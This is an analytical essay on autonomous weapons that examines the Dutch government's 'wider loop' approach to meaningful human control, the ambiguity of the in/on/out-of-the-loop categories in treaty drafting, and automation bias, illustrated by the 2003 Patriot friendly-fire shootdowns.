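The argument can be tested on a weapon that works like the Harpy. Suppose a navy launches one over an area of open sea where enemy warships are operating. Its criteria match the air-defence radar those ships carry, and reconnaissance has found no other vessels there with a similar radar. The commander does not know which ship the weapon will hit, but he knows any ship it hits will be a military objective with few civilians nearby. If he also knows from tests how often the weapon misreads a signal, he has what the three components require. AIV and CAVV likewise expected that the use of autonomous weapons on the high seas would generally satisfy humanitarian law. Some risk remains, because a neutral warship with the same radar might sail into the area during the flight. The commander can reduce this risk by choosing a smaller area or a shorter flight.

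Now suppose the commander sends the same weapon over a town. It recognises the radar as reliably as before, but recognising a radar is not enough to determine how many people are standing beside the antenna, or whether destroying it is worth their deaths. The commander would have to judge this before launch, for every street where a radar might be switched on and every moment of a flight that can last for hours. AIV and CAVV wrote that nobody can justify deploying an autonomous weapon if its impact on civilians cannot be quantified in advance. They also thought it highly unlikely that such weapons would be able, within ten years, to weigh military advantage against civilian harm themselves. By their standard, a commander should almost never launch the weapon over a town.

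A weapon with broader criteria could also mistake civilian objects for targets. The advisers borrowed an example from Article 36, a weapon that recognises vehicles by their heat and shape and so might attack a school bus. Following Article 36, they wrote that the risk to civilians grows, and human control shrinks, when a weapon operates for longer, over a wider area, with broader criteria, or among more people and objects that might fit those criteria. This list covers the bus, which the weapon mistakes for a target, better than it covers the radar in the town, which the weapon identifies correctly but bystanders are still killed in the attack.

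It is not entirely clear whether the commander in the town lacks meaningful control or has it and misuses it. If he cannot know who will be near the radar, he lacks the information that the second component requires, and so lacks control. If he knows that a market surrounds the only radar in the area and launches anyway, he seems to have full control and to be using it to commit a crime. AIV and CAVV allow for this when they write that control is meant to make compliance with the law easier, and that whether forces comply depends on the people who decide. But if a commander can have meaningful human control and still break the law, such control cannot by itself separate lawful attacks from unlawful ones.

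### The Dutch position in Geneva

In its letter of 4 March 2016, the Dutch government accepted the advisers' definition and their wider loop, in which it included the rules of engagement, the instructions on force that the military draws up for each mission. It agreed that no accountability gap arises when people exercise meaningful control in that wider loop. It rejected in advance the development and use of fully autonomous weapons, but did not support a moratorium on them. The advisers had argued that much of the technology is civilian, that nobody could say exactly what a moratorium would cover, and that only five states had backed one in April 2015. The government added that the International Committee of the Red Cross also considered a moratorium unfeasible. In the statement the advisers quoted, however, the Red Cross said only that it was not calling for a ban or a moratorium at that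 time.

The Dutch government also simplified the advisers' argument. It said they held that meaningful human control exists if a weapon is deployed through the targeting process, because people then make informed and conscious choices. But the advisers' components of control include whether people actually have the information they need, and a staff can complete all six phases of the targeting process with poor intelligence. Elsewhere in the letter, the government described fully autonomous weapons as those without meaningful human control in the wider loop. This definition is broader than one based on excluding humans from the loop. Taken literally, it would make a Harpy a fully autonomous weapon whenever an ill-informed officer launched it.

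The advisers had asked the participants in the Geneva talks to agree quickly on what an autonomous weapon is and what meaningful human control means, and to treat the loop as the entire targeting process. The Dutch government agreed that definitions were needed. At the annual CCW meeting on 12 November 2015, it had already called for a formal group of governmental experts to study meaningful human control further, among other things. A number of countries thought it was too early for such a group, and the members settled for a third informal meeting in April 2016. There the Netherlands intended to propose an interpretative guide to existing law, which could include examples of good practice. The guide fitted the wider-loop argument, because if the targeting process already provides control, states mainly need to explain their existing rules. The government agreed with its advisers that meaningful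 human control required no new rules.

### Is the wider loop too permissive?

By 2019 critics were calling this the Dutch approach. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control Over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, judge it overly permissive. They accept that it may work to some extent for deliberate targeting, if planners know the targets exist and can locate them with reasonable certainty. They find it largely unhelpful for dynamic targeting, because the planners have not yet seen the target. Their most serious concern is the use of such weapons among civilians. The state must take care of the civilian population throughout an attack, but none of its agents can influence what happens after activation. Loitering weapons make this worse, because the conditions that justified the launch may change while the weapon is searching.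 They also quote the Red Cross, which said the same year that "human control in the wider loop" does not adequately capture what humanitarian law requires.

The best reply is that commanders are already responsible for weapons they cannot call back. A gunner cannot recall a shell, and a pilot who fires a fire-and-forget missile cannot stop it if a bus drives up to the target. The legal test is what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time of the attack. If a lack of control after launch made a weapon unacceptable, most weapons in history would be unacceptable too. The wider-loop approach also still limits what commanders may do. AIV and CAVV say that the delay between activation and attack and the complexity of the weapon call for greater restraint from commanders, who cannot use either as an excuse.

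This reply assumes that existing practice is a sound benchmark. Ekelhof, who had observed the Dutch committee's work, was sympathetic to looking at the whole process. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), she argued that military targeting practice should be the core of any analysis of meaningful human control. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog, she complained that most discussions look only at the operator and the weapon during its use. But she also pointed out that the concept of meaningful human control assumes people do exercise control over the weapons they use now. The comparison with shells and missiles depends on that assumption.

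Even if the comparison with shells and missiles is true, it does not hold for every weapon. Humanitarian law also requires an attacker to suspend or cancel an attack when it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. A shell is in the air so briefly that this duty rarely has any practical effect after firing. The Harpy may search for hours, and in that time the people who launched it may learn from a drone or a radio call that a convoy of refugees has reached the area. They then have a duty to stop the attack but no means of doing so. The reply therefore succeeds for short flights against known targets, and probably for longer searches over an empty sea, but it does not answer the objection when the search is long and civilians are present.

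The two sides are closer on such cases than the word "permissive" suggests, since the Dutch advisers would also condemn most launches over a town. They differ over who should decide. AIV and CAVV leave the judgement to the commander, case by case, and hold him responsible afterwards. Amoroso and Tamburrini want states to agree in advance that a human chooses the targets, with specific exceptions for weapons such as guns that defend a ship against missiles. The Dutch approach would let an officer send a Harpy over a port if he had studied it and thought the risk to its inhabitants acceptable, while Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a person to choose each radar before the weapon attacked.

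## Why the three categories could not draw a legal line

If states are to agree on a rule in advance, as Amoroso and Tamburrini wanted, its terms must be precise enough that every reader classifies a given weapon the same way. A commander can manage with looser terms because he judges one attack at a time, but officers, manufacturers and foreign governments will all apply a treaty's terms to weapons its drafter has never seen. AIV and CAVV did not say where their three terms fell short of this standard. Other writers did, some of them years before the Dutch advice and some too late to have influenced it.

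### Which loop?

The most common complaint is that speakers do not say which loop they mean. In *Understanding "The Loop"*, an article on regulating drones, Marra and McNeil (2013) wrote that the debate relied on language too imprecise to show how drones differed from earlier weapons. DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, makes much the same complaint in *The End of the Loop* and wants the Department of Defense to stop judging artificial intelligence by whether a human is in or on the loop.

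His everyday example is adaptive cruise control, which slows a car when it detects something ahead. The same driver in the same car can be in the loop or on it, depending on what the loop covers. If it covers all of driving, the driver is in it, because the driver steers and turns the system on and off. If it covers only controlling speed and distance, the driver is on it, watching the machine do the work.

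The same problem arises in the military with the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet that the US Air Force is developing to fly beside a piloted fighter. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in 2022 that the pilot would essentially be "calling plays", as in American football. DiNapoli doubts that calling a play puts the pilot in the loop, and finds it tempting to say the pilot is on the loop. But he also cites Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former Secretary General of NATO, who considers a human out of the loop if they only give the initial order.

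A British training card, *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, produced in collaboration with the defence ministry's research laboratory, makes the same point about a homing missile, since a pilot decides to launch it but takes no part in guiding it. The card adds "over", "beside" and "after" the loop to the usual three positions, but warns that the meaning of all six depends on how broadly one draws the loop, so the extra terms do not remove the ambiguity.

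Marra and McNeil tried to clarify the terms by writing that "the loop" in these debates is Boyd's OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model that engineers, soldiers and the public already share. This helps in comparing systems, because one can say that a computer observes and orients while a crew decides. But it does not specify which cycle is meant. A missile, a pilot and a campaign commander each go through one, and the shorter cycles take place inside the longer ones. Marra and McNeil also concede that the four stages overlap in time and that the model greatly oversimplifies.

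The qualification that Scharre and Horowitz attached to each term, "for selecting and engaging specific targets", is a better answer. With it, the question about the uncrewed jet becomes whether the pilot chose the aircraft that the jet attacks. Much of the ambiguity is therefore carelessness, and speakers could avoid it by including the qualification.

The words that Scharre and Horowitz added are still hard to interpret. *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016) reports that Heather Roff, a researcher at Arizona State University and Oxford, objected to the Pentagon's similar definition by asking whether "select" really means "detect". "Specific" is also unclear, because four known radars are a specific group of targets but "every radar in this valley" may not be.

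The Dutch advisers, AIV and CAVV, still had this problem after they dropped the loop terms. In 2015 their main example of an autonomous weapon was the Harpy. In 2021 they kept the same definition but listed the Harpy as a semi-autonomous weapon, a type they said cannot initiate lethal force without human intervention. The Harpy fits that description only if launching it counts as the intervention. Readers therefore still have to decide whether to look for human intervention in the individual attack or in the wider loop.

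### Weapons that change category

Even if everyone agrees on which loop they mean, a weapon may not stay in one category. Patriot moves from "in" to "on" when its crew switches it to automatic mode. DiNapoli quotes the legal scholar Brian Cox on a system that can work with a human in, on or out of the loop, "depending on the preference of the operator". A treaty that banned one of these categories would have to specify whether it banned such a system entirely or only in that setting.

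The category can also change during an operation. DiNapoli asks what to call the uncrewed jet if it briefly leaves its assigned task to deal with a sudden threat to the piloted aircraft. The pilot's order has not changed, but the jet is now attacking something the pilot did not choose.

A weapon's category can change when its data link fails. A distant supervisor depends on a radio or satellite connection, which terrain, a fault or enemy jamming can cut. A munition that had a human on the loop may then have nobody on it, even though its software and orders are the same. The crew of a close-in gun can still disable it by hand, but nobody can do that to a munition fifty kilometres away.

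One solution is to classify uses instead of weapons, as humanitarian law mostly does. States could also require a weapon to hold its fire whenever its link drops, so that a human would be on the loop for every attack. This would work for some weapons, but it gives up a large part of what armed forces want from autonomy. Scharre and Horowitz list among its advantages the ability to keep operating when communications are poor or absent. An enemy who knew that a munition would not fire without its link could also easily defend against it by cutting the link.

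Even with a perfect link and a single mode, the boundaries between the categories are gradual. The Harpy and the HARM differ mainly in how long they can search. The sensor-fuzed weapon releases several smaller munitions that each home in on a tank. Scharre and Horowitz put it in the first category because its user launches it at a known group of vehicles. If it flew for longer and covered a larger area, its target would gradually change from that group to any vehicles in the area.

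Sea mines raise a similar problem. Scharre and Horowitz say that discussions of autonomous weapons generally exclude ordinary mines, which are simple and stay where people put them. They treat the encapsulated torpedo mine differently, because a passing ship causes it to release a torpedo that then searches for a target. Its trigger may be just as simple as an ordinary mine's, but its explosive can travel much farther from the place a human chose.

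A legal rule can draw a line between differences of degree by setting a number, as a speed limit does. The usual definitions of the loop terms set no maximum search time or area, and no minimum time for a veto.

The law professor Rebecca Crootof offers another defence of imprecise terms in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016). She points out that the law of war already forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature or cause unnecessary suffering. Both rules are clear at the extremes and leave room for honest disagreement in between. For example, campaigners once argued that anti-personnel landmines were inherently indiscriminate, and the United States replied that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not.

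Crootof was defending meaningful human control, and her argument supports the loop terms less well. A broad standard requires people to examine the circumstances of each case, whereas a category is supposed to spare them that work. It cannot do so if they must examine the circumstances to decide which category applies.

### Being informed and being in control

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the loop metaphor itself. To an engineer, a loop is a path that returns to its starting point. Wilson and colleagues accept that Sheridan's diagrams of remotely supervised machines show a real loop that includes a person, but they deny that most deployed decision systems contain anything similar. Information enters such a system from many sources and a decision comes out, but nothing routinely carries the result back to those sources, so the person who reviews the decision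 works at one point in a linear process.

The argument mainly concerns software that helps to make decisions in fields such as health care and finance, so it needs care when applied to weapons. A homing missile steers by feedback, and Phalanx checks whether it has destroyed its target, so the word "loop" is accurate for weapons like these. It fits less well when software recommends targets to a headquarters. The analyst who approves a target may never learn what the strike hit, and the software may receive no correction either.

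The other half of their criticism, that "in the loop" has two meanings, matters more for weapons. In ordinary English, keeping a colleague "in the loop" means keeping him informed, usually without expecting him to do anything, whereas a person in a control loop is there to act. Wilson and colleagues find both senses in older research on automation, where poor "out-of-the-loop" performance mainly referred to people who had lost track of the situation. A minister who promises to keep a human in the loop could therefore be promising that a person will decide or only that a person will be told. Wilson and colleagues call language "humanwashing" when it uses the human's presence to make a system look as good as possible.

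An operator may have information about a weapon but no control over it, or the reverse. For example, an operator watching live video from a munition that has no abort command can see a mistake coming but cannot stop it. Another operator may have a working abort button but no way of recognising a mistake, because they cannot see what the munition is about to hit.

Scharre and Horowitz largely avoid this criticism, at least on paper, because their definition of a human on the loop requires the ability to both monitor and halt the weapon. By that test, neither operator is on the loop. But if neither chose the target, both are "out of the loop", like someone who launches a Harpy, although one would need a radio command to be on the loop and the other would need a camera.

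### Roff's objection

Roff goes further than the critics who find the phrase ambiguous. She told Conn in an interview that the idea of keeping a human in the loop may be "hindering our ability to think about what's wrong with autonomous systems". She starts from what the British defence ministry calls the Empty Hangar Problem. Nobody expects to walk into a hangar and find that an aircraft has decided by itself to go to war. People will always decide to use these weapons, so there will always be a human in some loop. Because this is true of every weapon, an official who offers it as reassurance hasn't addressed the problems that any particular weapon raises.

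For Roff, the real difficulty is that commanders have a moral obligation to take precautions and weigh proportionality in each attack, and they cannot pass this obligation to a machine. She had also surveyed 284 deployed systems from major manufacturers in Russia, China, the United States, France and Germany, recording which of some twenty capabilities each had, including navigation, homing and target identification. She combined these capabilities into three indices: self-mobility; self-direction, which concerns identifying targets; and self-determination, which concerns setting goals, planning and communicating. Most "smart" weapons scored high on the first two, but few if any had capabilities of the third kind.

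She concluded that developers were working towards systems that could take on more tasks, and vaguer ones. The loop terms describe this trend poorly. A munition instructed to "hit this type of radar" and a future one instructed to "suppress the air defences here" might both have humans out of the loop, but the second instruction leaves far more for the machine to determine.

Roff's criticism is less fair to people who used the terms carefully. Human Rights Watch based its 2012 case for banning the weapons on the three categories, so the categories evidently did not stop it from thinking about what was wrong with the weapons. Under Scharre and Horowitz's definition, a person who decides to send an aircraft out of its hangar is not in the loop unless that person has also chosen the target. Roff's argument works best against people who switch to a broader meaning of "the loop" whenever someone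 questions the narrow one.

DiNapoli's worry is almost the opposite of Roff's fear that people will point to the launch order and ignore the attack. He thinks that concentrating on the loop makes policymakers look at the last button and overlook the people who act earlier, and encourages them to "slap a human in" the process. He takes the phrase from *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), which advises lawmakers to regulate the whole system of human and machine, not just place a person in it carelessly. Both worries are reasonable, because the people Roff and DiNapoli have in mind mean different things by "the loop".

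### One munition, three labels

These problems can combine in a single attack. Suppose an officer launches a loitering munition and authorises it to attack air-defence radars of a certain type within an area of 100 square kilometres for two hours. An operator at a ground station receives data from the munition and can order it to abort, but the link sometimes fails. If the area is a square with ten-kilometre sides, a munition flying at the Harpy's top speed of 185 kilometres an hour would cross it in a little over three minutes and could fly about 370 kilometres in the two hours.

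The officer can argue that a human is in the loop. Reconnaissance has shown that one enemy battery with four radars of this type is in the area, and he wants all four destroyed. He has selected a specific group of targets, as the Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon requires, and the munition will attack nothing else if his information is right. But the label depends partly on what he knows. His argument would be much weaker if he knew only that some radars were probably in the area, even though the munition, its settings and its flight would be identical.

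The operator can say that she is on the loop, because she watches the munition's data and can call it off while it chooses which radar to attack and when. The Pentagon defines a supervised weapon by what its design allows, and this one's designers gave her the means to intervene.

A critic can say that in some attacks everyone is out of the loop. If the link is down for 12 of the 120 minutes and the failures come at random, about one dive in ten will begin when nobody can stop it. But the link could be least reliable where the munition is most likely to find a radar, because the enemy has most reason to jam signals around the equipment it is defending.

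All three are using the words correctly, but the officer is describing the choice of targets, the operator the design, and the critic the moment of attack. Scharre and Horowitz's definitions would narrow the dispute to whether a human had decided on these specific targets and, if not, whether a human could monitor and halt the attack. A lawyer would still have to settle how specific the officer's knowledge must be and how often a link may fail before supervision no longer counts.

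### Three draft rules

Writing the terms into a treaty raises the same questions. The table shows how three simple rules would apply to existing weapons, using Scharre and Horowitz's definitions where they give an answer. The third rule is taken literally to require that someone be able to watch the weapon and stop it.

| Draft rule | Weapons it would catch | Weapons it would miss |
|---|---|---|
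| Ban all weapons with humans out of the loop | Harpy; the PMK-2 torpedo mine; on some readings, ordinary sea mines and anti-tank mines | Phalanx, Goalkeeper and Patriot; homing missiles; armed drones such as the Reaper |
| Require a human in the loop | All the weapons caught by a ban on "out of the loop"; also Phalanx, Goalkeeper, Patriot in automatic mode, and systems that protect vehicles, such as the Russian Arena | Reaper; Iron Dome when an operator approves each shot; homing missiles; loitering munitions that need approval for each strike |
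| Require a human on the loop | Harpy; the PMK-2; mines; also homing missiles, torpedoes and shells that nobody can stop after firing | Phalanx, Goalkeeper and Patriot; Reaper; cruise missiles that accept new orders in flight |

The ban on weapons out of the loop would cover the fewest weapons, but some important states own them. Israel makes the Harpy and, according to Scharre and Horowitz, has sold it to Turkey, South Korea, India and China. They also report that Russia and China have the PMK-2. These states would give up a way to destroy air defences without risking a pilot, or to threaten ships without keeping a submarine in place. Any one of them could block the ban in a forum that works by consensus.

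Ordinary mines would cause a separate argument. ASPI Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* (2017), written during that November's UN meeting on these weapons, says that naval and anti-tank mines select and engage targets without operators, though humans define what they respond to. A government that relied on mines would want to know before signing whether the ban covered them. The rule would also be easy to evade. If a manufacturer fitted the Harpy with an abort link, the weapon would have a human on the loop whenever the link worked, and the treaty would need to define how reliable the link must be, because the term "on the loop" does not.

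The ASPI Strategist article calls the requirement for a human in the loop a very clear line for drafting a ban, but adds that it would rule out many weapons already in use, including Phalanx, guns that shoot down incoming artillery rounds, and long-established mines. Scharre and Horowitz list at least thirty states that have or are developing supervised defences, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council and the Netherlands. These states would object that an incoming missile can arrive before a sailor has approved the shot. Crootof similarly says that some defences can engage a threat before any human knows of it, and that requiring active human thought about each engagement might expose troops to unnecessary danger.

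Scharre and Horowitz argue from cases like this that if a rule covers weapons that armed forces have used widely for decades without significant concern, it has almost certainly missed what is new about future weapons. This is a good prediction of what states will accept, but a less convincing test of what the law should say. A weapon may have caused little concern only because crews used it in places with few civilians.

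The line is also less clear than the ASPI Strategist article suggests. It says that Patriot would comply because a human must press a "Confirm" button before it fires, but this is true only in semi-automatic mode. Negotiators would have to decide whether an army could keep a Patriot battery with an automatic mode if it promised not to use that mode. Loitering munitions raise the reverse problem. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) notes that many current ones reportedly need an operator's approval before they strike. These would be lawful for as long as their owners kept that step.

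An exemption for defensive weapons, an option ASPI Strategist mentions, would satisfy many of the objectors, but its drafters would have to define "defensive". They could use the limits that Scharre and Horowitz observed in the use of existing systems. Those limits are workable criteria, but they concern the target, the place and the people nearby, so the phrase "in the loop" would do little to determine which weapons were allowed.

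The requirement for a human on the loop would prohibit more weapons than the ban on weapons out of the loop, which permits both other categories. A homing missile is lawful under the ban because its pilot chose the target, but it fails a literal requirement for supervision because nobody can stop it after launch. Most shells and torpedoes fail too. The Block IV Tomahawk cruise missile would pass because it has a link for retargeting in flight, but a cruise missile without such a link, which might fly for hours beyond recall, would fail. Almost every armed force in the world would object to this rule. If the drafters changed it to "in or on the loop", it would be equivalent to the ban, with the same loophole for an unreliable link.

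Supporters of stricter control would have their own objection. According to ASPI Strategist, an abort button makes meaningful control possible but does not guarantee it, because its operators may be distracted, overwhelmed with data or dead.

The article also considers a much looser rule, which would require at least one human in the wider loop. It expects technologically advanced states to favour this rule because it would let their weapons attack without waiting for human thought. Its only example of a machine with nobody in the wider loop is Skynet, the computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. A treaty with this rule would therefore ban no weapon that its signatories owned, though many states would probably sign it.

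### Approval or veto

"Meaningful human control" avoids some of these problems because it does not name a position for the human, but it can also hide a disagreement that the loop terms would expose. Crootof imagines three states that all accept the principle but interpret it differently. State X takes it to mean that an informed human approves each of the weapon's actions, which is a human in the loop. State Y thinks it enough that an operator can oversee the weapon and veto its actions, which is a human on the loop. State Z considers the original programming to be sufficient control. X would prohibit the loitering munition over its 100 square kilometres unless someone approved each dive, Y would permit it as long as the abort link worked, and Z would permit it even without a link.

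Crootof does not see this as a reason to reject the principle. States often agree on a broad statement first and settle its meaning later, as they did with the right to life despite their differences over abortion and capital punishment. She would, however, rule out any interpretation of human control that puts soldiers and civilians at greater risk for the sake of more control. Her example is a commander choosing between a precision-guided munition and a crewed bomber. The munition is often safer for both sides, and she does not want that safety sacrificed to a strict reading of human control.

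This is a sensible way to reach an agreement, but X and Y might not realize until after signing that they had agreed to different things. If they had had to choose between "in the loop" and "on the loop" in the draft, they would have found out during the negotiations, and there might have been no treaty. The loop terms were bad at producing consensus partly because they required each government to choose between approval and a veto. It is still useful to ask any delegation that says it supports human control which of the two it wants.

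## Why a human in the loop may still not be in control

Requiring human approval of every attack does not specify what the person approving must know, how much time they need, or whether a refusal would change anything. The United States made a similar point in Geneva, although it did not want the talks to focus on "human control" at all. Its paper for the August 2018 GGE session, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*, describes an operator who has meaningful control over every aspect of a weapon but only presses a button "reflexively" to approve the strikes the weapon recommends. The United States argued that such an operator exercises little if any judgement over the use of force.

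This person is much like the operator in the Dutch advisers' example, who presses a button whenever it lights up. The term "in the loop" covers both of them, as well as someone who studies each proposed strike for ten minutes.

The United States also argued that automation can improve judgement by handling basic tasks so that the operator has more time to understand the wider situation. It added that even a machine that takes control away from a person may carry out that person's intentions, and gave the example of a US Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and then returns control to the pilot. This example is weaker than the argument about the button because practically every pilot wants to avoid the ground, so engineers can build that intention in beforehand. They cannot build in a judgement about whether destroying a particular truck is worth the lives of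 the people standing next to it.

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes the passage about the button and identifies two forms of human control in American policy. Direct control includes an operator's power to override the machine. Indirect control is the trust people can place in the machine's performance, which depends on design and testing. The operator in the American example has full direct control but doesn't use it, so civilians near the target depend entirely on how well the engineers designed and tested the machine.

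### Twenty seconds for one missile, two for each of ten

Operators sometimes press the button reflexively because they have no time for anything else. Suppose a ship's radar detects an anti-ship missile 6 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second. It will hit the ship in 20 seconds. If ten arrive together and one operator has to consider each in turn, the operator has two seconds per missile.

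Both figures overstate the time the operator has. The radar and computer need time to establish what they have detected, and the gun has to destroy the missile at some distance from the ship. If detection takes four seconds and the missile must be hit at least 1,500 metres away, which takes off another five seconds, the operator has eleven seconds for a single missile, or about one second for each of ten. In that second the operator would have to notice the symbol, recall which friendly aircraft are nearby, decide and move a hand.

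Approval and veto fail differently under this pressure. Suppose the operator gets through only four of the ten. If the gun needs approval, the other six missiles reach the ship unopposed. If it fires unless vetoed, it fires at all six without anyone having considered whether it should. A navy will sensibly prefer the veto when everything approaching at that speed is a missile, but the veto doesn't protect the crew if one of the six is a friendly aircraft.

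### How much does the operator add?

An operator with plenty of time may still have nothing to contribute. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to measure the contribution. For a weapon that classifies objects and an operator who decides whether to engage them, their formula is:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

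Z is the outcome (whether the system engages an object), and Y is the machine's classification of that object. H is Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. It is the sum of −p × log₂ p over the possible outcomes, where p is the probability of each, so it is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 bit for a fair coin toss. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the machine's classification is known. The result is 0 if the classification determines the outcome and 1 if it gives no information about it.

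Suppose a machine examines 100 objects and classifies 50 as targets. One operator approves all 50 and engages nothing else. The classification then fully determines the outcome, so H(Z | Y) is 0 and the operator's share of responsibility is 0. Another operator has a camera that the machine does not use, and rejects 10 of the 50 after checking its pictures. This operator engages 40 of the 100 objects, so H(Z) is about 0.97 bits. The outcome is still certain for the 50 objects that the machine classified as non-targets. Of the 50 it classified as targets, one in five is not attacked, so the uncertainty for that group is about 0.72 bits. Averaging over all 100 objects gives an H(Z | Y) of about 0.36 bits, and the operator's share is 0.36 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.37.

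| What the operator does | H(Z) | H(Z \| Y) | Resp(Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves all 50 targets without looking | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Checks all 100 objects carefully and agrees with the machine each time | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects 10 of the 50 because of the camera | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Tosses a coin for each of the 100 objects | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four operators are in the loop. The second and fourth rows also show the measure's limits. An operator who checks carefully and always agrees scores the same as one who never looks, even though the careful operator would have caught a mistake if there had been one. The operator who flips a coin gets the maximum score. The formula measures how much a person influences outcomes, not how good that influence is, so a low score is a reason to investigate a system but does not prove that its operator is useless.

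Douer and Meyer avoid the coin-tosser by assuming a perfectly rational operator who knows how reliable the machine is and whose own information about each object is independent of the machine's. The operator in their model has the final word on every engagement. In their calculations, one object in five is a real target. The operator's share falls below 20 per cent when the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and is close to zero when the machine is more than three times as good. When the two are equally good, the share is 40 to 60 per cent if both are accurate and 60 to 80 per cent if both are poor. The share is higher in the second case because the operator has little reason to defer to a poor machine.

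Even a careful operator with enough time can reasonably defer to a much better instrument, and doing so leaves the human with almost no influence over what the weapon attacks. The main exception is a disagreement about values. An operator who is far more reluctant to risk hitting a civilian than the people who set the machine's threshold were will overrule the machine more often. Douer and Meyer found that, with a machine three times as sensitive as the human, a large difference of this kind raised the human share from below 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent.

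They also found that a human in the loop and a human on the loop could have exactly the same share, and concluded that simple demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". This result depends on leaving time out of the model. It makes no difference whether an operator has to press a button to fire the weapon or to stop it from firing if time is unlimited, but it matters a great deal if the operator can get to only four missiles out of ten. Their worry about blame does not depend on that assumption. An operator may be fully liable in law for an attack they barely influenced, and so become what other researchers call a "moral crumple zone", the part of a system that absorbs the blame when the whole fails.

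### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon, has described the system as having automated operations with "man-in-the-loop" human override. In automatic mode, however, Patriot fires unless the crew stops it, so the crew is only on the loop.

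The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF board of inquiry's findings, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its display indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly towards it. The crew electronically queried the aircraft's identification system but got no response, because the system had a fault that the airmen did not know about. The crew had about one minute to decide. It fired, and both airmen died instantly. FlightGlobal, drawing on a separate report by US Central Command, described the operators as newly trained and said they were monitoring up to 50 tracks.

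The board found that the Patriot crew had complied with its rules of engagement. But the computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. They were so broad that a Tornado descending to land met them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning separation from headquarters, not automatic firing. The Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice identifying false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

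The Ministry of Defence wrote that the crew launched the missile, but did not name the firing mode. A clue to the mode comes from John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on air defence systems for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls that after the Tornado's loss, units put their launchers on standby so that the system could "remain in automatic engagement mode" without firing. Commanders apparently wanted another check before any launch.

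That precaution played a part in the second shootdown, in early April. A Patriot radar reported a nonexistent ballistic missile, an error investigators attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker near where the missile should have been and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) lists the dead in the two incidents as Kevin Main and David Williams, the Tornado's crew, and Nathan White of the US Navy.

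An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unwarranted and attributed it to hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. The director resembles the operator Douer and Meyer describe, who takes the blame. The director had given the order that caused the launch and had the means to stop the missile, but either did not know or had forgotten that "ready" now meant "fire".

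The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and certainly or probably destroyed every one. The operating protocol was largely automatic and the operators had learned to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack. But this war had nine ballistic missile engagements and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. With so many friendly flights, even a very accurate system is dangerous. Mistaking just one friendly flight in 5,000 for a missile would produce about eight false alarms alongside the nine real ones, and a crew that trusted every alarm would be wrong nearly half the time.

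*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an earlier study for the Army, identified automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, as a cause of the shootdowns. Hawley traced this bias to decisions that others had made years before. Designers had automated what they could and left the rest to the crew, without establishing whether people could reasonably do it. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it detected, but the warnings were not included in training. The Army's inquiry called the system "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

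The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, and its full report, as quoted by Hawley, asked for "more of a 'man-in-the-loop' philosophy". The board used the loop term for the remedy, while the manufacturer had used almost the same words to describe the system that had failed. Hawley was more specific about the remedy, arguing that supervision is effective only if soldiers, not the machine, ultimately make the decision to fire, and that uncritical agreement with the machine does not count.

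### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists divide the mistakes that automation bias produces into errors of omission, when people do nothing because the machine gave no alarm, and errors of commission, when they act on its bad advice. The Tornado was lost through an error of commission. People can also make the opposite mistake and reject a machine's good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, did not believe it.

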